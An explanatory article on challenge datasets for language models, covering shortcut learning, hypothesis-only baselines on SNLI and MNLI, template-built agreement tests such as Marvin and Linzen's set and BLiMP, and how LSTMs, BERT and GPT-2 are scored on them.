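# Challenge datasets for language models, from grammar tests to HANS

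## What can a high test score hide?

A challenge set, or challenge dataset, is a test set that deliberately includes cases where a particular wrong strategy gives wrong answers. Researchers use these sets to distinguish language models that have learned a rule, such as how verbs agree with their subjects or when one sentence implies another, from models that have learned a strategy that merely works on ordinary test data. A language model is a program that learns the patterns of a language from a very large body of text, usually by practicing predicting missing or upcoming words.

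Challenge datasets are older than neural language models. They became an active research area around 2018, as models began to approach human scores on standard benchmarks and some researchers studied how the models did it. A high score can mislead because of how people usually make benchmarks.

### Training data, test data and shortcuts

The makers of a benchmark collect examples, label each with the right answer, and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The model learns from the training set, and the developers hold back the test set until the end. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes this random split as common practice for several decades. Test data produced in the same way as the training data are called *in-distribution*, and test data produced in a different way are called *out-of-distribution*.

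A random split catches a model that has only memorized its training examples, because it will do badly on examples it wasn't trained on. But if the model has learned a rule that holds only in that dataset, the split won't reveal it, because the test examples have the same quirks as the training examples.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy problem to show how a high test score can hide a shortcut. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned only the shapes' positions. At least three rules fit the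 training pictures equally well: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test drawn from the same distribution could have shown which rule the network had learned.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on most training and ordinary test examples but is not the rule the task calls for. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people decide which rule that is. Nothing in the star pictures makes shape rather than position the right basis for an answer.

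### Natural language inference, and BERT

Much of the evidence about shortcuts in language tasks comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Most datasets have three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction (it cannot be true if the premise is) and neutral (it may or may not be true).

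The first NLI dataset large enough to train neural networks was the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They used photo captions as premises and paid about 2,500 crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. Each worker read a caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In the example given in the instructions, the premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

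This produced 570,152 pairs, of which the researchers set aside 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. They also had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these. The labels are therefore mostly sound, so we have to look elsewhere for what is wrong with SNLI.

Photo captions are a narrow kind of English, with little talk of time, belief or possibility. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, among them fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone calls. The result, MultiNLI or MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Five genres appear in the training data. The test data come in a "matched" part from those same five and a "mismatched" part from the other five, so the corpus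 has a modest out-of-distribution test built in. (The word "challenge" in the paper's title means only that the corpus is hard; MNLI is an ordinary benchmark.)

Most early work on NLI shortcuts concerns models trained on a few million pairs at most, with no prior knowledge of English beyond word vectors. That changed with BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018) and trained in two stages. First, they selected 15% of the word pieces at random from 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, masked most of these, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They then *fine-tuned* the model, which means they trained it further on data for one task. For NLI, they added a single output layer and adjusted all the network's parameters on labeled pairs, which took an hour or less on one of Google's specialized processors.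 The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% on matched MNLI and 85.9% on mismatched, more than four points above the best earlier system.

For comparison, individual annotators' labels matched the majority label 88.7% of the time on the MNLI pairs that Williams and colleagues checked. From these two figures alone, a reader could easily conclude that BERT understood implication about as well as a crowdworker.

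### Classifiers that never receive the premise

A few months before BERT appeared, two groups had already independently found reason for doubt. They trained classifiers on the hypotheses and labels alone, with the premises removed. Because an NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, these classifiers should have done no better than a program that always gives the most common label. With three labels in nearly equal numbers, that program is right about a third of the time.

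*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier based only on which words and pairs of adjacent words a text contains. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used InferSent, a neural NLI model that was competitive at the time, and gave it only the hypothesis. Both models did far better than the baseline. The MNLI figures for InferSent come from the development data because the test labels were not public.

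| Data | Most common label | fastText, Gururangan and colleagues | InferSent, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, matched | about 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | about 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

What were the classifiers using? To find out, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their pointwise mutual information with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

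The value is high when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. The team first added 100 to every raw count so that a word that happened to occur twice with one label could not reach the top of the list. The top words for contradictions included *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*. Entailed hypotheses were associated with generic words such as *animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors*, and with vague quantities (*some*, *at least*, *various*). Neutral hypotheses were associated with modifiers like *tall*, *sad* and *popular*, superlatives like *favorite*, and the word *because*.

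Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label: p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word). In their SNLI list, *Nobody* occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. *Sleeping* occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions.

The workers' task explains these patterns. Workers who have to contradict one caption after another about people doing things soon discover that they can just write that the people are sleeping. To make a neutral sentence, they can add a purpose or reason that the caption leaves open. The worked example in the SNLI instructions also contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers. Length was another clue to the label. Neutral hypotheses had a median of 9 words and punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones had 7 or fewer.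 Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so no single word accounts for much of the classifier's 67% accuracy, which must come from many small habits combined.

A hypothesis-only score above the baseline does not always mean the data is bad, though. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten NLI datasets, and it clearly beat the baseline on six. One of the six asks about the properties of things in a sentence. On that dataset, the classifier correctly accepted that some experts "were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. A person would give the same answers without the premise, using knowledge of the world, or at least of words. Treating the word *sleeping* as evidence of contradiction is much harder to defend.

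A full NLI model also receives the premise, so it might ignore the give-away words even when a dataset can be solved with them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into *Easy* examples, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and *Hard* examples, which it had labeled incorrectly. They then trained three leading NLI models in the normal way. The best scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. On matched MNLI, the same model scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard.

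The paper's conclusion that the models "rely heavily" on these artifacts seems a little strong. The Hard part contains only examples that fastText got wrong, so a model that used only the cues fastText had found would score near zero there. The score of 72.7% therefore means that the models were using the premise a good deal. Some Hard examples may also be hard for unrelated reasons, such as a doubtful label. Still, a drop of around twenty points is large, and it can't be seen in the overall score of 86.5%.

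Such a dataset is also hard to clean afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one deletes every contradiction that contains *no*, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels instead.

The same test is still useful, partly because the problem persists. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a 2025 study of bias in model-written NLI data, language models wrote the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers. A hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own test data and 88% on the GPT-4 data, so GPT-4 seems to have reproduced the crowdworkers' habits even more consistently. A similar test for multiple-choice benchmarks gives the model the answer options without the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a score of 51% on this test for MMMU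 Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each. The model saw neither the image nor the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flags items with shortcuts by a majority vote of three language models that answer without the question.

Hypothesis-only scores are lower on some newer datasets. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two large models scored between 21% and 29% when given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected by chance. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the models had the opportunity to learn the dataset's patterns from training hypotheses, as the classifiers of 2018 did.

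### Challenge sets

An out-of-distribution test can fail to expose a shortcut. The mismatched part of MNLI has genres absent from the training data, but a fastText classifier given only the hypothesis scored almost as well there (52.3%) as on the matched part (53.9%). The same workers had written the hypotheses for both parts in response to the same three requests, so most of the words that gave away the label carried over.

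A bigger change in the data can produce a bigger drop in accuracy without showing what caused it. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, where it got 60.7%. The same model got 86.7% when trained on SNLI. We can't tell from these two scores whether the gap comes from the vocabulary of captions, a slightly different idea of what "neutral" means, or a shortcut that works in one corpus and not the other.

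A challenge set tests whether a model relies on one suspected shortcut, using cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. The score doesn't show whether the model relies on other shortcuts.

Linguists built related test sets long before neural networks became dominant in the field. In the mid-1990s, *TSNLP* (Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues) presented suites of roughly 5,000 short test items each for English, French and German, some of them deliberately ungrammatical. *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996), from the FraCaS project, presented a set of inference problems on topics such as quantifiers, plurals and ellipsis. Stanford NLP's version contains 346 problems. These suites aimed to cover a language's phenomena systematically, whereas the newer sets, according to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), tend to focus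 on a few properties of interest.

Researchers now build such sets in three main ways, and the differences affect what a bad score means.

Some researchers search for a model's errors directly. They start with an example the model labels correctly and look for an altered version, as close to the original as possible, that the model labels differently. Changes to an image can be too small to see, but a word can't be changed that slightly, so for text researchers use typos, synonyms or an extra sentence. This method is good at finding failures, but it selects examples that a particular model got wrong, and someone still has to work out which wrong rule, if any, explains the errors.

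Others edit existing examples. According to the same survey, two groups in 2018 replaced specific words in SNLI pairs with synonyms, antonyms or more general terms, then checked the results by hand. The edited sentences stay close to what people wrote. But manual work is slow, and sets made entirely by hand typically have only hundreds of examples.

The remaining method uses *templates*, sentence patterns with slots that a program fills from word lists. Suppose the suspected shortcut is to label any hypothesis containing *not* a contradiction. A template could pair the premise "The [person] was asleep" with the hypothesis "The [person] was not awake". Every pair it generates is an entailment, so a model using the shortcut would get them all wrong. A second template, with the same hypothesis but the premise "The [person] was awake", would supply true contradictions, so a model could not succeed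 by always answering "entailment". With fifty nouns for the slot, the two templates give a hundred examples that differ only in ways the researcher chose. Many grammar tests use templates to produce minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. HANS, an NLI challenge set from 2019, uses templates to produce its premises and hypotheses. The drawback is that template sentences often sound unnatural, and a model may make mistakes because of the odd wording as well as the rule being tested.

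## How are grammar tests built and scored?

Early grammar tests for neural language models mostly concerned subject-verb agreement in English. A present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*. The subject is often the noun just before the verb, so a model can get most verbs right by making them agree with the nearest noun. This shortcut fails on *the key to the cabinets is on the table*, where *cabinets* comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Linguists call such a noun an *attractor*. People sometimes make this agreement error too, and psychologists had been studying it since at least the early 1990s.

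### Sentences taken from text

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb for *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. To test a language model, they gave it the words before the verb and compared the probabilities it assigned to the verb's singular and plural forms, such as *writes* and *write*. The model was correct if it gave the higher probability to the form in the original sentence, so nobody had to label the answers by hand.

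Most of these sentences are easy. The researchers trained one network to guess whether the verb was singular or plural from only the common nouns before it, and it was wrong 4.2% of the time. An overall score on such a set therefore shows very little about grammar. The informative sentences are the few with attractors. The team found them with a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, and kept 90% of all the sentences for testing to have enough of these rare cases.

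Real sentences are natural and varied. But parsers make more mistakes on complicated sentences, which are the ones that matter here. Meaning can also reveal the answer. In *People from the capital often eat pizza*, a model could choose *eat* over *eats* because people eat pizza and capitals don't, without identifying which noun is the subject.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, tried to remove this help from meaning. They took sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text in which people have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence, and chose those with at least three words between the two words that have to agree. A program then made nine nonsense variants of each sentence by replacing every content word (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical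 form. It left words like *the* and *for* alone. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The last verb still has to be *finds* rather than *find*, but the meaning of the sentence gives no clue to this.

Nonsense sentences control for meaning better than the Wikipedia set does, but they have drawbacks. Only 41 English sentences, in two constructions, survived the selection. The word replacement also ignores which verbs can take an object, so *stays the shuttle* is already bad English before the model reaches the verb being tested. Nonsense is harder for people as well. Italian speakers chose the right form in 94.5% of the original Italian sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense versions. If a model's accuracy also falls by a few points on nonsense, that alone isn't much evidence that it had been using meaning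 as a shortcut.

### Building pairs from templates

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, stopped searching for sentences and generated them. Each of their templates is a small set of rewrite rules. For the simplest kind of agreement, the rules are:

- Simple agreement → D MS MV
- D → *the*
- MS → *author*, *pilot*, …
- MV → *laughs*, *smiles*, …

D stands for determiner, MS for main subject and MV for main verb. A program replaces each symbol with a word from its list, in every possible combination, and pairs each sentence with a copy in which the verb has the wrong number, such as *The author laughs* with *The author laugh*. Ten human subjects, each in the singular and plural, and seven verbs or verb phrases (*laugh*, *swim*, *smile*, and *be* with *tall*, *old*, *young* or *short*) give the simple construction 10 × 7 × 2 = 140 pairs.

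To test attractors, a longer template adds a preposition and a second noun. Marvin and Linzen included all four combinations of singular and plural, even the two in which the second noun has the same number as the subject and so isn't an attractor. The table below shows why this is useful. For each combination, it lists the correct verb and the verb that each of three shortcuts would produce.

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Agree with the nearest noun | Always singular | Plural whenever there are two nouns |
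|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer near the parent | smiles | smiles | smiles | smile (wrong) |
| The farmer near the parents | smiles | smile (wrong) | smiles | smile (wrong) |
| The farmers near the parent | smile | smiles (wrong) | smiles (wrong) | smile |
| The farmers near the parents | smile | smile | smiles (wrong) | smile |

All three shortcuts score 50%, the same as guessing, but each gets a different pair of rows wrong. If the test had only the two middle rows, a model that always chose the singular would be indistinguishable from one that guessed.

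A fourth shortcut, agreeing with the first noun, would get every row right. It fails on sentences from other templates, such as *The bankers knew the officer smiles*, where the verb agrees with the second noun. A model therefore can't pass both kinds of test by always picking the first noun or always picking the last.

Combining words at random would also produce sentences like *the apple laughs*. Marvin and Linzen avoided most of these by writing separate templates for people and for things. In their templates, authors and pilots can laugh or be tall, and movies and books can be good or "bring joy to people". The resulting sentences are bland but make sense, so the set falls between real text and the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues.

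In *The senator smiles and laughs*, a model could choose *laughs* over *laugh* just because *smiles and laughs* is the more common sequence. The researchers therefore added a version with a long phrase between the two verbs, as in *The manager writes in a journal every day and likes to watch television shows*. They also wrote templates for reflexive pronouns (*The senators embarrassed themselves*, not *herself*) and for *negative polarity items*, words such as *any* and *ever* that, roughly speaking, need a negation earlier in the sentence.

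Combining short word lists produces many sentence pairs. For one construction, ten human subjects, six prepositions, ten second nouns, seven verbs and four number combinations give 16,800 pairs. The paper reports about 350,000 pairs in the whole set, but this seems to be a count of sentences, because its figures for each construction add up to 337,072 sentences, or about 168,500 pairs. Goldberg (2019), who reused the set in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, counts 152,300 pairs without the negative polarity items, which fits the lower total.

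The number of pairs overstates their variety, because the 16,800 pairs use only 33 different nouns, prepositions and verbs in total. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) later kept the sentence structures but filled them with random words. This combines the template method with the nonsense method and allows a separate score on nonsense sentences for each construction.

### BLiMP

The best-known set of this kind is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) presented in *BLiMP*. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, which the researchers group into 12 areas of English grammar. Here are five of the twelve:

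| Area | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Verbs and their objects | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Questions ("islands") | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |
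| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. |

Linguists wrote the templates for BLiMP. They checked several syntax textbooks to make sure the topics were standard, and included only contrasts that they could express as two sentences of equal length differing in at most one vocabulary item. This requirement excludes many contrasts. For example, BLiMP covers only a few special cases of ellipsis, because leaving words out usually changes the length of a sentence.

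The vocabulary has over 3,000 items, compared with fewer than 200 in Marvin and Linzen's set. The linguists marked each item with its grammatical properties and some facts about its meaning, so that the program could choose words that go together. The templates are looser than the rules above. If a template calls for a verb phrase, the program picks any verb and adds whatever that verb requires, such as an object or a subordinate clause. Both sentences in the pair get the same verb phrase.

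To check the labels, 20 people each judged five pairs from every set, choosing the more acceptable sentence in each pair. A set stayed in BLiMP if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and only two sets failed. Overall, the majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, which is the figure people usually quote. Individual judges agreed 88.6% of the time, and the paper uses this figure as the human score when comparing people with models.

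The check covered 335 of the 67,000 pairs, and the majority judgment differed from the label on about a dozen of them. It effectively tests the templates, so it could easily miss a faulty sentence from a good template.

Some BLiMP sentences are strange, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues reply that the two sentences in a pair are equally strange, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. This seems mostly right for a single pair. But *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticizes the templates for often producing sentences with little structural variety, which the reply doesn't address. A thousand pairs with nearly the same structure are much weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated pairs.

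Other researchers have used the same method for languages with far less text. Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) built sets for Basque, Hindi and Swahili in *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, using about 300 words per language. They applied BLiMP's rule for keeping or dropping a set, and two of the Swahili sets failed it.

### The scoring rule

An ordinary language model gives a probability for each possible next word, but it doesn't label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. We can calculate the probability of a whole sentence from the word probabilities, but we can't use a probability threshold to decide which sentences are grammatical. Any threshold above zero would exclude some grammatical sentences, because there are infinitely many of them and their probabilities can't add up to more than one.

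Marvin and Linzen therefore compare only the two sentences of a pair. For a sentence *W* with words *w*₁ to *wₙ*, the total log-probability is:

log P(W) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of a word given all the words before it. A pair counts as correct if:

log P(grammatical sentence) > log P(ungrammatical sentence)

The model's accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 50%. The size of the difference doesn't matter.

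Here is one pair worked through with invented numbers. The logs are base 10, so −3 means a probability of one in a thousand.

| Word | *The farmer near the parents smiles.* | *The farmer near the parents smile.* |
|---|---|---|
| The | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| farmer | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| near | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| the | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| parents | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| smiles / smile | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| full stop | −0.6 | −1.0 |
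| **Total** | **−13.2** | **−13.4** |

The grammatical sentence has the higher total, so the pair is scored as correct. Its probability is still only about one in 16 trillion, which again shows why a probability threshold would not work. The five words before the verb add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the result.

In this example, though, the model gives the wrong verb the higher probability (−3.2 against −3.4), and the correct sentence scores higher overall only because of the full stop. If we compared the two verbs alone, as Linzen and colleagues and Gulordava and colleagues did, the pair would count as an error. Comparing single words is a stricter test of the verb choice, because nothing after the verb can affect the result. Warstadt and colleagues give a similar example: *are numerous* is a far more likely phrase than *is numerous*, so *The cats are numerous* could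 score higher even if the model gave *is* the higher probability after *The cats*.

The scoring methods gave broadly similar results overall on the parts of BLiMP where they could be compared, with some exceptions. With whole-sentence scoring, one model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on agreement, apparently because the words after the verb often overturned a correct choice. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark that includes BLiMP, divides each sentence's total score by its number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes). This can change a result only when the two sentences in a pair have different numbers of tokens.

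### Why "ever" needs the whole sentence

The single-word comparison works only if the error lies in one word and the words before it are enough to reveal it. Negative polarity items such as *ever* don't meet this condition. Marvin and Linzen's simplest pair is *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here*. The sentences differ only in the first word, and both *No* and *Most* can begin a grammatical sentence. The second sentence becomes ungrammatical only at *ever*, which appears in both. Comparing P(*No*) with P(*Most*) would only show which word is more likely to start a sentence.

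Whole-sentence scoring can handle the pair, but the score still includes that difference between *No* and *Most*. Marvin and Linzen's simplest model, which relied on counts of sequences of up to five words, got only 6% of these pairs right, when guessing would get about 50%. Marvin and Linzen suggest that the model was choosing the more frequent opening, *most students*, and concede that this part of their dataset worked less well than the agreement part.

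Another way to test such pairs is to compare the probability of the same word after two beginnings. Here, P(*ever* | *No students have*) should be higher than P(*ever* | *Most students have*). Warstadt and colleagues call this the two-prefix method. It leaves out the probabilities of *No* and *Most*, so it looks like the better test for this pair.

### Scoring BERT

BERT needs a different method. It uses the words on both sides of a gap, so its probabilities don't combine into the probability of a sentence in the way shown above.

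Goldberg's solution was to hide only the verb. He gave BERT *the game that the guard hates ___ bad* and compared its scores for *is* and *are*. But BERT can also read the words after the verb, which sometimes reveal the answer, as *doctors* does in *the men are doctors*. Goldberg therefore left out sentences from real text where the hidden verb was *is* or *are*. He also had to drop the negative polarity items, and 23,368 pairs with verbs such as *swims* that aren't single items in BERT's vocabulary, so his scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

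Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, evaluated a score for whole sentences. They hide each token in turn, take the log-probability of the right token given all the others, and add up the results:

PLL(W) = log P(w₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(wₙ | all other tokens)

PLL stands for pseudo-log-likelihood. It is called "pseudo" because the sum isn't the log-probability of the sentence. PLL can still rank the two sentences of a minimal pair, including pairs with *ever*, but it needs a separate calculation for every token.

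Kauf and Ivanova (2023) also point out a flaw in this scoring method in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. BERT splits words outside its vocabulary into pieces. If it splits *swims* into *swim* and *s*, the *s* remains visible as a hint when the method hides *swim*, so the word's score is too high. Their correction also hides any later pieces of the same word. They found that the choice of score affects results even on BLiMP, where the two sentences in each pair are nearly identical.

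### The choice of verbs

All of these scores depend on which verbs the researchers put in the templates. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a few hand-picked verbs can overstate or understate a model's ability. The score is too high if a model handles *laugh* and *smile* correctly but fails on most other verbs, and too low if it fails on the chosen verbs but handles the ones it would produce itself.

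They found cases of the second kind in BERT. One template is *The senators that the skater ___ are young*, with the verbs *like*, *hate* and *love*. BERT gave *like* a higher probability than *likes*, so it got only two of the three verbs right. But none of these verbs was among its top predictions. It gave *meets* a probability of 0.20, against 0.048 for *meet*, and also gave *encounters* and *sees* much higher probabilities than *encounter* and *see*.

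An earlier study, *Does BERT agree?* (2019), had already replaced the usual two candidates with all words of the same part of speech, an average of 1,468 per sentence. What Newman and colleagues add is a distinction between two questions. Can the model choose the right form of any verb? And when it produces a verb itself, how likely is the form to be right? Each question has its own metric. Let *c* be the beginning of a sentence (for BERT, the words on both sides of the gap), *L* a large list of verbs, and *v*₊ and *v*₋ the right and wrong forms of a verb *v*. The *equally weighted* score (EW) is the share of verbs for which the right form has the higher probability:

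EW(c) = (number of verbs in L with P(v₊ | c) > P(v₋ | c)) / (number of verbs in L)

The *model-weighted* score (MW) adds up the probabilities instead:

MW(c) = Σ P(v₊ | c) / Σ [ P(v₊ | c) + P(v₋ | c) ]

Both sums run over all the verbs in *L*, and the researchers average each score over all the sentence beginnings. For example, suppose the beginning is *The keys to the cabinet ___*, the only verbs are *be* and *exist*, and a model gives *are* 0.6, *is* 0.1, *exist* 0.1 and *exists* 0.2 (again, invented numbers). A template with only *be* would give the model a perfect score. EW is 0.5, because the model gets one of the two verbs right, and MW is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

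The team compiled 3,562 verbs and, for each model, kept those with both forms in its vocabulary, which left between 980 and 1,265. They then scored two versions of BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and OpenAI's GPT-2, which predicts the next word from the preceding ones. The table gives some results for GPT-2 and the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters.

| Construction | BERT, hand-picked verbs | BERT, EW | BERT, MW | GPT-2, hand-picked verbs | GPT-2, EW | GPT-2, MW |
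|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| *The bankers knew the officer smiles* | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Across an object relative clause (*The farmer that the parents love swims*) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| BLiMP's verb agreement pairs | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

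For all four models and every construction, EW was equal to or lower than the score with hand-picked verbs, usually lower. So the original verbs did flatter the models, at least on the first question. MW was mostly higher than EW, which means that the models made more of their mistakes on verbs they were unlikely to produce. On object relative clauses, BERT's EW score was over 94% for the verbs in the top 90% of its probability and under 80% for those in the bottom 0.001%. (MW isn't directly comparable with the other two scores, since it adds up probabilities and they count right and wrong answers.)

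A larger list of verbs causes a problem because many English verbs are also nouns. After *The officer*, a model might give *experience* a high probability because the sentence could continue *experience is overwhelming*, and EW would count that as an agreement error. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues considered adding up the probabilities of all singular and all plural verbs, but decided against it partly for this reason. This ambiguity may explain some of the drop in the simple sentences and in *The bankers knew the officer ___*. Newman and colleagues say that the problem doesn't arise when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, but GPT-2's score still fell from 0.96 to 0.76 on sentences with a prepositional phrase in that position.

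## Do language models learn grammar, by these tests?

The earliest scores depended heavily on what a network was trained to do. Linzen and colleagues trained a small LSTM on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences to predict, from the words before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of the test sentences. They trained another LSTM of the same size as an ordinary language model, only to predict the next word, and it assigned the wrong verb form a higher probability in 6.78% of cases. That was worse than the 4.2% error rate of the network given only the common nouns, but the comparison is a little unfair because the noun network was also trained to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

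Attractors caused most of the difficulty. With no noun between subject and verb, the specially trained LSTM chose the wrong verb form for 0.4% of singular subjects and 1% of plural ones. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, these rates rose to 6.5% and 5.4%. With four attractors, the error rate was 17.6%, compared with up to 84% for the noun-only network. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get all of these attractor sentences wrong, so the specially trained LSTM had learned something better than that shortcut.

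The network also seemed to rely on small words that mark the structure of a sentence. When a relative clause contained one attractor, the network erred 9.9% of the time if the clause began with a word like *that*, and 25% of the time if it didn't, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill*.

The language model did much worse on such sentences. In a sample of sentences with one attractor, it was wrong 32.6% of the time, and on the hardest sentences it did worse than chance. The team also tried a Google language model with almost 2,000 times as many parameters, but it was still wrong 28.5% of the time with one attractor. They concluded in 2016 that predicting the next word was not enough to learn agreement, and that networks needed direct training on grammar.

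Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got better results from word prediction alone, using a larger and more carefully tuned LSTM than the small one of 2016. It chose the right form in 81% of their original English sentences and 74% of the nonsense versions. In Italian, the only language in which they also tested people, the LSTM scored 92.1% on the originals and 85.5% on nonsense, two to three points below the Italian speakers on each. Both the network and the people scored six or seven points lower on nonsense, so it is unlikely that the network relied mainly on meaning. In a later review, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, Linzen and Baroni (2020) accept that word prediction can teach a network a substantial amount about agreement, a milder verdict than Linzen's in 2016.

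### Where the LSTMs failed

Marvin and Linzen trained an LSTM of the same design on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia, and on their template sentences it often did no better than guessing. They compared it with a second LSTM that also learned to label each word with its grammatical role, a simple model based on word-sequence counts, and people recruited online, who saw both sentences of a pair and chose the more acceptable one.

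| Construction | LSTM | LSTM with grammar labels | Word-sequence counts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 94% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| *The bankers knew the officer smiles* | 99% | 93% | 79% | 93% |
| Two verbs far apart (*writes … and likes*) | 61% | 81% | 50% | 82% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 57% | 69% | 50% | 85% |
| Across a subject relative clause (*The officers that love the skater smile*) | 56% | 74% | 50% | 88% |
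| Across an object relative clause (*The farmer that the parents love swims*) | 50% | 57% | 50% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause (*love* in the same sentence) | 84% | 89% | 50% | 78% |
| Reflexive pronoun, simple | 83% | 86% | 50% | 96% |
| Reflexive pronoun across a relative clause | 55% | 56% | 50% | 87% |
| *No students have ever lived here* | 40% | 48% | 6% | 98% |

The extra training on grammar helped with most of the difficult agreement pairs but hardly with object relative clauses. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their sentences are harder than the ones Gulordava and colleagues could find in a fairly small collection of hand-parsed text.

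A score of 50% looks like guessing, but the results for each combination of singular and plural show something else. These are the figures for agreement across an object relative clause when the main subject is a person:

| Sentence | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes laughs | 83% | 96% |
| The author that the ministers like laughs | 51% | 90% |
| The authors that the minister likes laugh | 18% | 77% |
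| The authors that the ministers like laugh | 50% | 80% |

A model that agreed with the nearest noun half the time and chose a singular verb the other half would score 100%, 50%, 0% and 50% on these rows. The LSTM's scores follow nearly the same pattern, so its errors seem to come more from a mix of these two shortcuts than from random choices. People also did worst on the third row, but they were still right 77% of the time.

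The LSTM did better than people (84% against 78%) inside the relative clause, where the verb comes directly after its own subject. Marvin and Linzen think that nearby nouns mislead the network, whereas people confuse the sentence's two subjects even when one of them is far away.

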